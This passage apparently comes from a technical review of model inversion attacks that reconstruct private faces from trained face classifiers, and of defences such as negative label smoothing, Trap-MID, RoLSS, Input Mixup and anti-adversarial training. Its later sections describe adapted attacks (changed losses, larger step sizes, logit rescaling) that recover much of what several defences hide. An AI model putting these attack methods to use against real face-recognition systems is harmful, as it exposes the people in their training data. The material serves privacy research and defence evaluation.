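| ResNet-18, pixels deleted | 97.2% | 89.2% | 54.6% |

Deleting nearly all the pixels gave little protection beyond what the classifier's lower accuracy provided. The stronger IF-GMI attack reached 86.0% accuracy on the ResNet-152, compared with 88.6% on the network whose training was stopped early.

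Theoretical guarantees that bound only the error of unbiased estimates can seriously overstate how well a defence protects the training data. An unbiased estimate is one that is correct on average whatever the data are. No such estimate exists for deleted pixels, because they had no effect on the trained network, so by this measure they are perfectly protected. But a face generator is a biased estimator that fills in the missing parts using patterns learned from other faces, and the result can still look like the right person.

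The experiment is less decisive about information in general. The 2.2% of pixels remaining in the ResNet-152 test number about 1,100, as many as in a 33-by-33-pixel picture. The penalty selected them because they were useful for telling these people apart, and nearby pixels in a photograph resemble each other. The network may therefore have seen most of what distinguishes one face from another. The result does contradict the idea that leakage depends on how many private pixels the network sees. MIDRE hid 40% of each image and, in its own tests, protected far better than hiding 97% did here.

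### Leakage and vulnerability to adversarial examples

Torp and colleagues propose that these defences work by making the classifier rely more on invisible, non-robust features. An inversion search can then succeed without revealing anything about the person's appearance, but the classifier should also be easier to fool with small changes to an image.

To test this, they ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that look for a small change that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Robust accuracy is the share of images on which all four fail. At the usual limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel value, hardly any images survived with any of the models, so the researchers used much smaller limits. The results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, with pixel values from 0 to 1, were:

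| Training method | Attack accuracy (inversion) | Robust accuracy, limit 0.00001 | Limit 0.0005 | Limit 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.2% | 96.0% | 89.9% | 12.2% |
| BiDO | 78.0% | 92.3% | 84.7% | 12.1% |
| MID | 39.1% | 92.8% | 77.0% | 0.6% |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 86.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Models that leak less are easier to fool at the two larger limits. Across 18 models, two datasets and two architectures, the researchers predicted attack accuracy from ordinary test accuracy and robust accuracy at the three limits. The predictions matched closely, with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match). A simpler linear formula gave 0.93. They found no comparable relationship for defences that interfere with the attacker's gradients.

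The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the formula has five adjustable parameters for 18 models, which come from only a few training methods and so aren't really independent. With the IF-GMI attack, R² was 0.84 for the same kind of formula and 0.63 for the linear one. The researchers also report that ordinary test accuracy adds almost nothing to the prediction, but for most of the models it is nearly equal to robust accuracy at the smallest limit, which already supplies that information.

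MID fits the pattern less well. On CelebA, the MID classifiers leaked less than the undefended ones but were more robust at the largest of the three limits. At the smallest limit, the ResNet-152's robust accuracy against all four attacks combined was 57.4%, although no single attack had reduced it below 72%. For BiDO and the undefended model, the combined figure is almost the same as the lowest single one. MID's random layer probably explains the difference. If its predictions vary from run to run, an image has four chances to be misclassified, even when the attacks' changes have little effect. Part of what the formula counts as reliance on non-robust features may therefore be noise.

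### Anti-adversarial training

A correlation can't show that non-robust features cause the protection. Torp and colleagues therefore designed a training method that encourages a classifier to use them, and called it anti-adversarial training. Its loss is

L(x, y) + λ · min L(x + δ, y′), over all small changes δ, with y′ ≠ y

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to keep the right name despite a misleading change. This method teaches it to follow the change instead:

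1. Take a photograph x of person y and pick another person y′ at random.
2. Search for a tiny change δ that moves the current network's answer towards y′.
3. Adjust the weights so that the network answers y for the original photograph and y′ for the altered one.

The first part of the loss keeps the network accurate on ordinary photographs. Both photographs look the same to a person, so the network can meet both requirements only by using patterns that people can't see.

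The researchers trained ten ResNet-152 classifiers on FaceScrub and randomly assigned half of them to the new method. Average attack accuracy was 84% for ordinary training and 6.5% for anti-adversarial training. The model they used in their main comparison was 93.9% accurate on test photographs, about 2 points below the undefended one, and also did well against stronger attacks:

| Attack and private data | No defence | TL-DMI | Anti-adversarial training |
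|---|---|---|---|
| Plug and Play, FaceScrub | 88.2% | 19.0% | 5.8% |
| IF-GMI, FaceScrub | 98.7% | 42.0% | 8.4% |
| PPDG-MI, FaceScrub | 90.2% | 14.2% | 2.2% |
| Plug and Play, CelebA | 49.7% | 8.0% | 4.9% |
| IF-GMI, CelebA | 79.3% | 25.8% | 18.8% |

TL-DMI's test accuracy was lower on both datasets, by 3 points on FaceScrub and 13 on CelebA. The reconstructions from the new method were also much less like the target, as measured by FaceNet distance. In the Plug and Play Attack on FaceScrub, the average distance rose from 0.77 to 1.22, close to the value for the network with shuffled labels.

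The defence reduces robust accuracy, which fell from 96.0% to 11.9% at the smallest perturbation limit, 0.00001. A change of that size is less than a hundredth of one brightness level, so saving the picture as an ordinary image file would erase it. A change of one full level would survive, but it is larger than 0.0025, a limit at which the undefended classifier already gets only 12.2% right. The added weakness therefore matters most where an attacker can feed unrounded numbers straight into the network.

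Training was also less stable. Accuracy sometimes dropped sharply in later epochs, and training without random alterations to the photographs occasionally failed altogether. Increasing λ, the weight on the new term, did not always help. Raising it from 0.06 to 0.15 lowered test accuracy from 93.1% to 89.9% and increased attack accuracy from 4.9% to 7.1%.

The random assignment is good evidence that the added term lowers attack accuracy, but weaker evidence of how it does so. The weights may contain less information about each person's appearance, or the invisible patterns may misdirect the search even though the weights still contain that information. All three attacks in the table were designed for ordinary classifiers, so they can't distinguish between these explanations, but an attack adapted to the defence could.

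### What robust training does to privacy

Mejia and colleagues had examined the same trade-off in 2019 by attacking adversarially trained classifiers. According to Torp and colleagues, Mejia's team found that low-resolution inversion attacks that had previously failed succeeded against these classifiers. They attributed this to robust training giving a network features that are meaningful to people, which is also why robust classifiers can produce recognisable dogs and horses without a generator.

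The two studies support each other, since leakage increased when Mejia and colleagues raised robustness and fell when Torp and colleagues lowered it. Peng and colleagues' geometric experiment is consistent with this: classifiers whose gradients pointed more towards real faces leaked slightly more, until their accuracy dropped too far. Torp and colleagues also cite earlier work in which robust training often made classifiers more vulnerable to membership inference and to attackers who copy the model.

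Defending a classifier against adversarial examples can weaken privacy, and a defence against inversion can make it easier to fool. It is uncertain how much adversarial defences weaken privacy in modern face classifiers, because a generator already keeps the reconstructed images realistic and an ordinary ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub leaks so much that an increase would be hard to measure.

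## Defences that mislead the search, and attacks adapted to them

A defence can also make the search fail while leaving private information in the weights. Negative label smoothing, Trap-MID and RoLSS were designed to do this, and BiDO and MIDRE may partly work this way. Such a defence is only known to protect against the attacks that researchers have tested, because an attacker who changes the search may still find the information.

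### Label smoothing in both directions

Ordinary training aims for a confidence of 1 in the correct class and 0 in every other class. Label smoothing, a common way to improve accuracy, replaces these targets with

y′ = (1 − α)·y + α/C

where y is the one-hot vector for the correct class, C is the number of classes and α sets the strength. With three classes and α = 0.3, the target (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A negative α has the opposite effect. With α = −0.3 the target is (1.2, −0.1, −0.1), which no set of confidences can reach.

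The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is the confidence in that class minus the target for that class. With ten classes and α = 0.1, training therefore stops raising the correct logit once the confidence reaches 0.91. With a negative α, the target for the correct class is above 1, so training keeps pushing the correct logit up and the others down, however confident the classifier already is.

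*Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) first illustrated the effect on inversion with a small network that sorts points in a plane into three classes. The search started from a point in one class and stopped when the network's confidence in the target class passed 95%. With ordinary labels it took 763 steps and ended 3.23 units from the nearest training point of the target class. With positive smoothing it took 3,113 steps but ended 0.65 units away, because the network was confident only near its training points. With negative smoothing the network was confident almost everywhere except at the boundaries between classes, so the search stopped after 53 steps, just across the boundary and far from the training points. It stayed near the boundary even when the researchers let it run for 5,000 steps.

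They then ran the Plug and Play Attack on ResNet-152 face classifiers:

| Labels | FaceScrub: test accuracy | Attack accuracy | FaceNet distance | CelebA: test accuracy | Attack accuracy | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.3% | 0.71 | 87.1% | 81.8% | 0.74 |
| Positive, α = 0.1 | 97.4% | 95.2% | 0.63 | 95.1% | 92.9% | 0.61 |
| Negative, α = −0.05 | 91.5% | 14.3% | 1.23 | 83.6% | 26.4% | 1.04 |

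Positive smoothing increased leakage most when there were few photographs of each person. With ten each on FaceScrub, attack accuracy rose from 42.6% to 60.4%. But test accuracy also rose, from 66.1% to 81.5%, and more accurate classifiers usually leak more. In another experiment, the researchers stopped training early, when the classifiers had roughly the same test accuracy as the negatively smoothed ones. On FaceScrub, the positively smoothed classifier then leaked slightly less than the ordinary one (87.2% attack accuracy against 89.7%). On CelebA it leaked more (76.6% against 69.4%), but its test accuracy was also almost 3 points higher. Much of the extra leakage may therefore come from higher test accuracy.

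Lower accuracy can't explain the protection from negative smoothing. An ordinary FaceScrub classifier that stopped training at 91.7% test accuracy leaked 89.7%, compared with 14.3% for the negatively smoothed one.

Struppek and colleagues swapped classifiers between the attack's stages to find out which part fails. Attack accuracy fell from 83.3% to 70.2% when the negatively smoothed classifier chose the starting codes and the ordinary one guided the search. It fell to 17.1% when the roles were reversed. The choice of classifier for the final selection made little difference. During the search, the gradient from the negatively smoothed classifier kept changing direction, so later steps often undid earlier ones.

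A search can fail even though the classifier still contains the information the attacker wants. At low resolution, the label-only attack BREP-MI, which uses no gradients, succeeded on 49.0% of people with an ordinary classifier and on 48.7% with one trained with negative label smoothing.

The researchers also tested the defence with adversarial examples, following the gradient to change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Changes meant to cause any mistake succeeded on only 13.9% of FaceScrub photographs, compared with 100% for the ordinary classifier, which the researchers took as a gain in robustness. But changes meant to produce one randomly chosen wrong name succeeded on 98.5%. A chosen wrong name is still a mistake, so here too the low figure must come from a poor search. Smith and colleagues later ran AutoAttack at about the same limit on their own negatively smoothed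 classifiers and measured a robust accuracy of 0%.

### Trap-MID: planted triggers

Liu and Chen (2024), in *Trap-MID*, plant a trigger in the classifier for every person. Each trigger is a faint pattern that makes the classifier predict that person whatever face is in the picture, and the search can find it more easily than a face. The idea comes from a defence against adversarial examples that used similar patterns as bait so that it could recognise attacks.

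The method adds a trigger by blending it into the image:

x′ = (1 − a)·x + a·k

Here k is the trigger for the chosen person and a is normally 0.02. If a pixel has the value 0.5 and the trigger has the value 1 there, the blended pixel is 0.51. No pixel value can change by more than 0.02, or about five brightness levels. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Train a discriminator to tell blended photographs from ordinary ones.
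2. Adjust the triggers so that they escape the discriminator but still make the classifier give the chosen name.
3. Train the classifier to name ordinary photographs correctly and to answer with the trigger's name for blended ones. The blended photographs make up 20% of the loss.

The classifier receives randomly cropped, flipped and rotated versions of both kinds of photograph, because many attacks alter their images in similar ways. A trigger that worked only at exact pixel positions would fail after these changes.

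Liu and Chen prove that the classifier favours blended images over private ones more strongly, on average, when the triggers are more effective and less visible. They note that this does not guarantee that an attack will be misled. In practice, making the triggers less visible by lowering a from 0.05 to 0.03 cut PLG-MI's attack accuracy from 93.9% to 1.9%. PLG-MI's own discriminator probably rejects images with visible triggers.

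They compared Trap-MID with negative smoothing on VGG16 classifiers trained on CelebA at 64 by 64 pixels. Test accuracy was 86.2% without a defence, 82.0% with negative smoothing and 81.4% with Trap-MID. The attack accuracies were:

| Attack | No defence | Negative smoothing | Trap-MID |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | 14.3% | 7.8% | 0.2% |
| KEDMI | 56.5% | 32.5% | 9.2% |
| PLG-MI | 95.8% | 89.4% | 6.2% |
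| GMI with LOMMA | 67.6% | 48.9% | 41.6% |
| KEDMI with LOMMA | 79.5% | 77.7% | 61.3% |

Negative smoothing gave little protection against PLG-MI, whose max-margin loss uses the logits directly, though the reconstructions looked unnatural. Trap-MID nearly stopped PLG-MI. A detector flagged 78.7% of the images PLG-MI produced against Trap-MID as containing a trigger, at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary photographs.

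LOMMA partly avoids the triggers because its auxiliary networks learn only from ordinary public photographs, which contain no triggers, so the networks don't learn to respond to them.

Liu and Chen also adapted PLG-MI to their own defence. The adapted attack rewards images whose features in the target classifier resemble those of the public photographs with the same pseudo-label. Those photographs contain no triggers, so the reward steers the generator away from the trap. Attack accuracy rose from 6.2% to 74.3%, even though the attacker knew only that triggers existed. When the generator learned from FFHQ instead of CelebA photographs, the adapted attack reached 21.9%, or 31.0% if the attacker also knew how the triggers affect the classifier's features. Trap-MID protected much better when the attacker's photographs differed from the private ones, but when they matched closely, the attacker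 could still recover most of the information.

### RoLSS: removing skip connections

Residual networks such as ResNet-152 contain skip connections, which add a block's input to its output:

output = x + F(x)

With a skip connection, a block of layers outputs x + F(x) instead of F(x). If x is a single number and F has a slope of 0.1, a small change in x changes the output by 1.1 times as much, compared with 0.1 times without the skip connection. Skip connections therefore help the gradient travel back through many layers, which makes deep networks easier to train but also gives an inversion attack a stronger signal. RoLSS, introduced in 2024, removes the skip connections from the last stage of the network, while a variant, RoLSS-SSF, scales them down.

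In tests by Smith and colleagues, RoLSS reduced the Plug and Play Attack's accuracy on a FaceScrub ResNet-152 from 82.3% to 47.4%, and the classifier's own test accuracy from 94.3% to 88.6%. On CelebA, attack accuracy fell from 45.9% to 4.6%, but test accuracy fell from 84.5% to 53.7%. The defended CelebA classifier misidentifies almost half of its test photographs, so it has probably learned much less about the people. The CelebA result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a weaker gradient.

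### False certainty about strangers

Zhang and colleagues argue in *Confidently Wrong*, from November 2026, that BiDO, MIDRE and negative smoothing share a side effect that helps to explain their protection. All three make the classifier more confident about people it has never seen. The researchers gave each classifier CelebA photographs of people outside its training data and averaged its highest confidence over them. The results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, with the Plug and Play Attack, were:

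| Training method | Test accuracy | Mean confidence on strangers | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.4% | 0.42 | 85.9% |
| BiDO | 92.5% | 0.60 | 49.4% |
| MIDRE | 90.6% | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Negative smoothing | 92.2% | 0.90 | 16.0% |
| TL-DMI | 91.7% | 0.48 | 25.9% |
| Trap-MID | 93.1% | 0.35 | 70.4% |
| BiDO+ | 93.2% | 0.22 | 52.4% |
| Input Mixup | 94.6% | 0.27 | 10.9% |

They also trained eight versions each of BiDO, MIDRE and negative smoothing, with different strengths but similar test accuracy. Within each method, versions that were more confident about strangers leaked less, with correlations of −0.91 to −0.96.

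In their explanation, an attack nearly always begins with the face of someone who was not in the classifier's training data. An undefended classifier assigns such a face low confidence as the target, and the confidence rises as the face comes to resemble the target. A classifier with false certainty may assign it near-maximal confidence from the start. Zhang and colleagues mapped the confidence over a slice of the generator's latent space. High confidence covered a small area around the target in the undefended classifier, but spread over broad areas far from the target in the defended ones. Against the defended classifiers, the search reached near-maximal confidence early, the gradient shrank, and the face stopped moving towards the target. The small network in the plane had behaved the same way under negative smoothing.

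Results from BiDO+, which adds photographs of strangers to BiDO's training to remove the false certainty, weaken this explanation. Mean confidence on strangers fell from 0.60 to 0.22, but attack accuracy rose only from 49.4% to 52.4%, so most of BiDO's protection must have another source. Zhang and colleagues accept that false certainty is only one way to protect a model, and TL-DMI gives strong protection with almost no false certainty.

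False certainty makes a classifier less reliable for open-set recognition, where the operator normally rejects any face that the classifier identifies with confidence below a threshold. At a threshold that accepts 95% of photographs of known people, the undefended classifier wrongly accepted 19.4% of strangers, compared with 23.0% for BiDO, 27.8% for MIDRE and 97.6% for negative smoothing. In a watchlist system, each of these errors would match an innocent person to somebody on the list.

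The 97.6% overstates how badly negative smoothing mixes up strangers and known people. In the same test, the classifier gave a random photograph of a known person a higher confidence score than a random photograph of a stranger about 93.7% of the time, slightly more often than without a defence. Both figures can be right only if a small share of known faces score below nearly all strangers. A stricter threshold that accepts about 88% of known faces would then let through at most 20% of strangers. An operator willing to turn away more known people could therefore still use the classifier, even though the ordinary threshold fails completely.

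### Softening the outputs

Zhang and colleagues used temperature scaling to test whether false certainty causes the protection. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. With T = 5, the logits (10, 5, 0) become (2, 1, 0), and the confidence in the first class falls from 0.993 to 0.67. The order of the classes stays the same, so the classifier makes the same predictions.

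As T rose from 4 to 35 on the defended classifiers, the mean confidence on strangers fell from 0.90 to 0.37 and attack accuracy rose to 84%. The paper gives the starting attack accuracy as 24% in the introduction but 29% in the experiment section. It also doesn't identify which of the three defences these figures describe. In the opposite test, sharpening an undefended classifier raised its confidence on strangers from 0.38 to 0.94 and lowered attack accuracy from 90% to 56%.

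These results are hard to reconcile with the attack that the paper describes. Zhang and colleagues state that they ran the Plug and Play Attack with its default Poincaré loss, which does not change when every logit is divided by the same number. Temperature scaling should therefore leave the loss and its gradient unchanged. It could still affect the two selection steps, which rank images by confidence. But in the tests by Struppek and colleagues, searches against a negatively smoothed classifier still did poorly with better starting codes, and the final selection made little difference. A rise of more than 50 points would be easier to explain if the temperature experiment had used a loss based on confidence, such as cross-entropy.

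Whichever loss produced the 84%, the researchers had not changed the weights, so the defended classifier still contained most of the information needed for the attack. Anyone who has the weights can divide the logits by 35 too, so the experiment is also an attack on the defence.

### Input Mixup

Zhang and colleagues propose Input Mixup as a defence without false certainty. It is an older training technique that blends pairs of photographs and their labels:

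x̃ = λ·x₁ + (1 − λ)·x₂

ỹ = λ·y₁ + (1 − λ)·y₂

If a training image blends 70% of one person's photograph with 30% of another's, the classifier should assign the two people confidences of 0.7 and 0.3. The method draws the blending proportion λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, where a larger α makes even blends more common. (This α is unrelated to the one in label smoothing.) The researchers chose α = 2.5 for the FaceScrub ResNet-152 and used it everywhere else.

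On that classifier, Mixup lowered attack accuracy from 85.9% to 10.9% and test accuracy by only 1.8 points. Across two datasets, two architectures and two attacks, it had the lowest attack accuracy in seven of eight comparisons. With the Plug and Play Attack on the CelebA ResNet-152, its attack accuracy was barely lower than BiDO's (19.0% against 19.2%), but its test accuracy was almost 6 points higher. On both datasets, the classifier trained with Mixup was also less confident about strangers than an undefended one.

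Soft labels alone don't explain the protection, because positive label smoothing also uses them and left attack accuracy at 86.3%, so blending the images must matter. Mixup placed photographs of the same person further apart in the classifier's feature space and photographs of different people closer together. The attack's gradients were smaller, and it ended further from the target.

Mixup also reduced robustness much less than anti-adversarial training did. With adversarial changes limited to 0.0005 per pixel value, the robust accuracy of the FaceScrub ResNet-152 fell from 84.7% to 75.6% with Mixup and to 0% with anti-adversarial training. If Mixup's protection is real, privacy doesn't require a large loss of robustness. But the small gradients and a search that ends far from its target could also mean that Mixup only misled the attack. The study ran both attacks with their original protocols,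 so it didn't test whether an attacker could adapt to Mixup.

### A different loss and larger steps

Smith and colleagues had published such tests in October 2026. They kept the trained classifiers and generator fixed and made two simple changes to the Plug and Play Attack. They replaced the Poincaré loss with cross-entropy or negatively smoothed cross-entropy, and they raised the learning rate, which sets the step size, from 0.005 to 0.05.

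The negatively smoothed loss uses the same formula as the defence, with the chosen person in place of the correct class. Its derivative with respect to the target's logit is

p − (1 − α + α/C)

where p is the confidence in the target. With α = −0.05 and the 530 people in FaceScrub, the expression in brackets is about 1.0499. At full confidence, the derivative is therefore 1 − 1.0499, or about −0.05, whereas that of ordinary cross-entropy is 0. The attack can therefore keep raising the target's logit after the classifier is certain.

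The next table compares the standard attack on ResNet-152 classifiers with the best result from the standard attack and its two adapted versions, for 100 people per classifier:

| Training method | FaceScrub: standard | FaceScrub: best | CelebA: standard | CelebA: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% | 47.4% | 78.1% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 36.2% | 52.1% |
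| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 28.1% | 51.3% |
| MIDRE | 45.6% | 70.4% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| RoLSS | 47.4% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 7.2% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
| Negative smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| Input Mixup | 48.8% | 90.6% | 25.6% | 66.8% |
| Anti-adversarial training | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

Choosing the best of three attacks slightly favours the attacker, because a real attacker has no evaluation classifier to choose with. But the version with negative smoothing and larger steps was the best in most rows, so an attacker could use that one.

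The adapted attacks also extracted more from the undefended classifiers, so the defences lost less protection than the jumps in attack accuracy suggest. On FaceScrub, negative smoothing lowered attack accuracy by 28 points compared with no defence under the adapted attacks, down from 72 under the standard attack. Trap-MID's advantage shrank from 42 points to 10. On CelebA, the classifier trained with MID leaked more than the undefended one.

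Against negative smoothing on FaceScrub, attack accuracy reached 46.7% using cross-entropy with larger steps, and 69.2% using the negatively smoothed loss with the same steps. The last 22 points probably come from the gradient that remains at full confidence. Struppek and colleagues had already tested cross-entropy and the same tenfold learning rate against their own defence, but separately. Cross-entropy raised attack accuracy from 14.3% to 23.6% and larger steps raised it to 19.4%, so the defence looked sound. The two changes are evidently more effective together, which is easy to miss when testing one at a time.

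The same changes don't help every attack. With IF-GMI, they raised attack accuracy on the negatively smoothed FaceScrub classifier from 8.7% to 53.2%, but lowered it on most other classifiers, including the undefended one. The negatively smoothed CelebA classifier also resisted the adapted Plug and Play Attack. It is unknown whether that classifier leaks less information or a different kind of search would work against it.

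A classifier's gradients are a poor guide to how much it leaks. When a FaceScrub classifier was trained with negative label smoothing, its gradients traced the eyes, nose and mouth and lay closer to the generator's surface than the undefended classifier's did. The standard attack still failed. The adapted attack succeeded against Trap-MID, even though that classifier's gradients looked much less like a face. Smith and colleagues tried to predict attack accuracy from the alignment score alone, but the score explained almost none of the variation among held-out classifiers. This weakens the score as a measure of risk, though a generator may still help a search by discarding unnatural changes.

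### Whether Mixup withstands adapted attacks

The two autumn studies disagree most about Mixup. Zhang and colleagues found that it gave strong protection with little downside. In tests by Smith and colleagues, the best adapted attack left Mixup only 6 points below the undefended classifier on FaceScrub and 3 points below on CelebA.

The two teams tested different versions of the defence, however. Smith and colleagues used α = 0.4, a setting meant to improve accuracy, and their Mixup classifiers were more accurate than the undefended ones. With α = 0.4, one of the two photographs contributes less than 10% of the blend in about 48% of cases, compared with about 3% with α = 2.5. The weaker setting, α = 0.4, therefore often leaves a photograph almost unchanged, while α = 2.5 trains the classifier mostly on obvious mixtures.

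This difference may explain why the standard attack reached 48.8% in one study and 10.9% in the other, but it doesn't show that stronger blending would survive an adapted attack. On FaceScrub, the standard attack's accuracy was as low against negative smoothing as against Mixup, yet negative smoothing lost most of its protection when the search changed. Until someone runs the adapted attacks on a classifier with α = 2.5, the 10.9% measures only how well Mixup resists two particular searches.

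Anti-adversarial training was the only method in the table whose results hardly changed on either dataset. That makes a misdirected search a less likely explanation for its protection, but doesn't rule it out, because the adapted attacks were generic and made no use of how this defence works. Smith and colleagues treat anti-adversarial training as an experimental tool, not a practical defence.

### An adversarially trained judge

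Smith and colleagues also scored the same reconstructions with a second, adversarially trained Inception-v3. Adversarial training should make the model respond less to invisible patterns and more to visible features of the face. This model was 93.3% accurate on real FaceScrub photographs, compared with 96.9% for the usual evaluation model.

The effect depended on how the target classifier had been trained:

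| FaceScrub target | Usual judge | Adversarially trained judge | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
| Adversarial training, limit 0.01 | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| Adversarial training, limit 0.031 | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |

Robust classifiers seem to leak less than an ordinary one when measured with the usual judge, contrary to the earlier finding that robust training weakens privacy. With the new judge, they leak about twice as much. Smith and colleagues conclude that the usual judge misses much of the leakage from robust classifiers, but they don't treat either judge as the truth.

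Each judge gave its highest scores to targets trained the same way it was. Those scores could therefore reflect mistakes shared by judge and target as well as real likeness, the problem that led Ho and colleagues to try a multimodal judge. FaceNet, which belongs to neither group, ranks one robust classifier slightly ahead of the ordinary one and the other slightly behind. These gaps are much smaller than the twofold difference, so the new scores are better evidence that the choice of judge matters than that robust classifiers leak twice as much.

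### How well robustness predicts leakage

Torp and colleagues' formula for predicting attack accuracy from test accuracy and robust accuracy covered only undefended classifiers and those defended with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI. Smith and colleagues proposed that defences which interfere with the gradient had looked like exceptions because the standard attack failed on them.

They fitted the formula to 16 classifiers of the original kinds and used it to predict leakage for 32 others, which included negative smoothing, Trap-MID, RoLSS, MIDRE, Mixup and adversarial training. The typical error is in percentage points of attack accuracy:

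| Attack | Judge | R² on the other classifiers | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Usual | 0.60 | 28 points |
| Best of three | Usual | 0.66 | 21 points |
| Standard | Adversarially trained | 0.70 | 16 points |
| Best of three | Adversarially trained | 0.74 | 16 points |

The predictions improved with both changes, so robustness seems to be related to leakage beyond the original defences. But much of the improvement comes from the new judge, which gives high scores to adversarially trained targets. These make up a quarter of the 32 classifiers and are by far the most robust. A judge that gives higher scores to robust features would strengthen the relationship even if leakage had not changed. With the usual judge, the adapted attacks give a smaller gain in R².

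Individual cases also show that the formula omits important factors. On FaceScrub with ResNet-152, TL-DMI and Trap-MID had almost the same robust accuracy at all three limits, with about 84% and 86% at the smallest and 0% at the other two. Their test accuracies were within 4 points of each other. Yet the best attack reached 45.9% on TL-DMI and 87.3% on Trap-MID. The gap remained with the adversarially trained judge, where the figures were 33.8% and 65.5%. Low robustness therefore does not guarantee privacy, and an operator could not use a robustness test in place of an attack.
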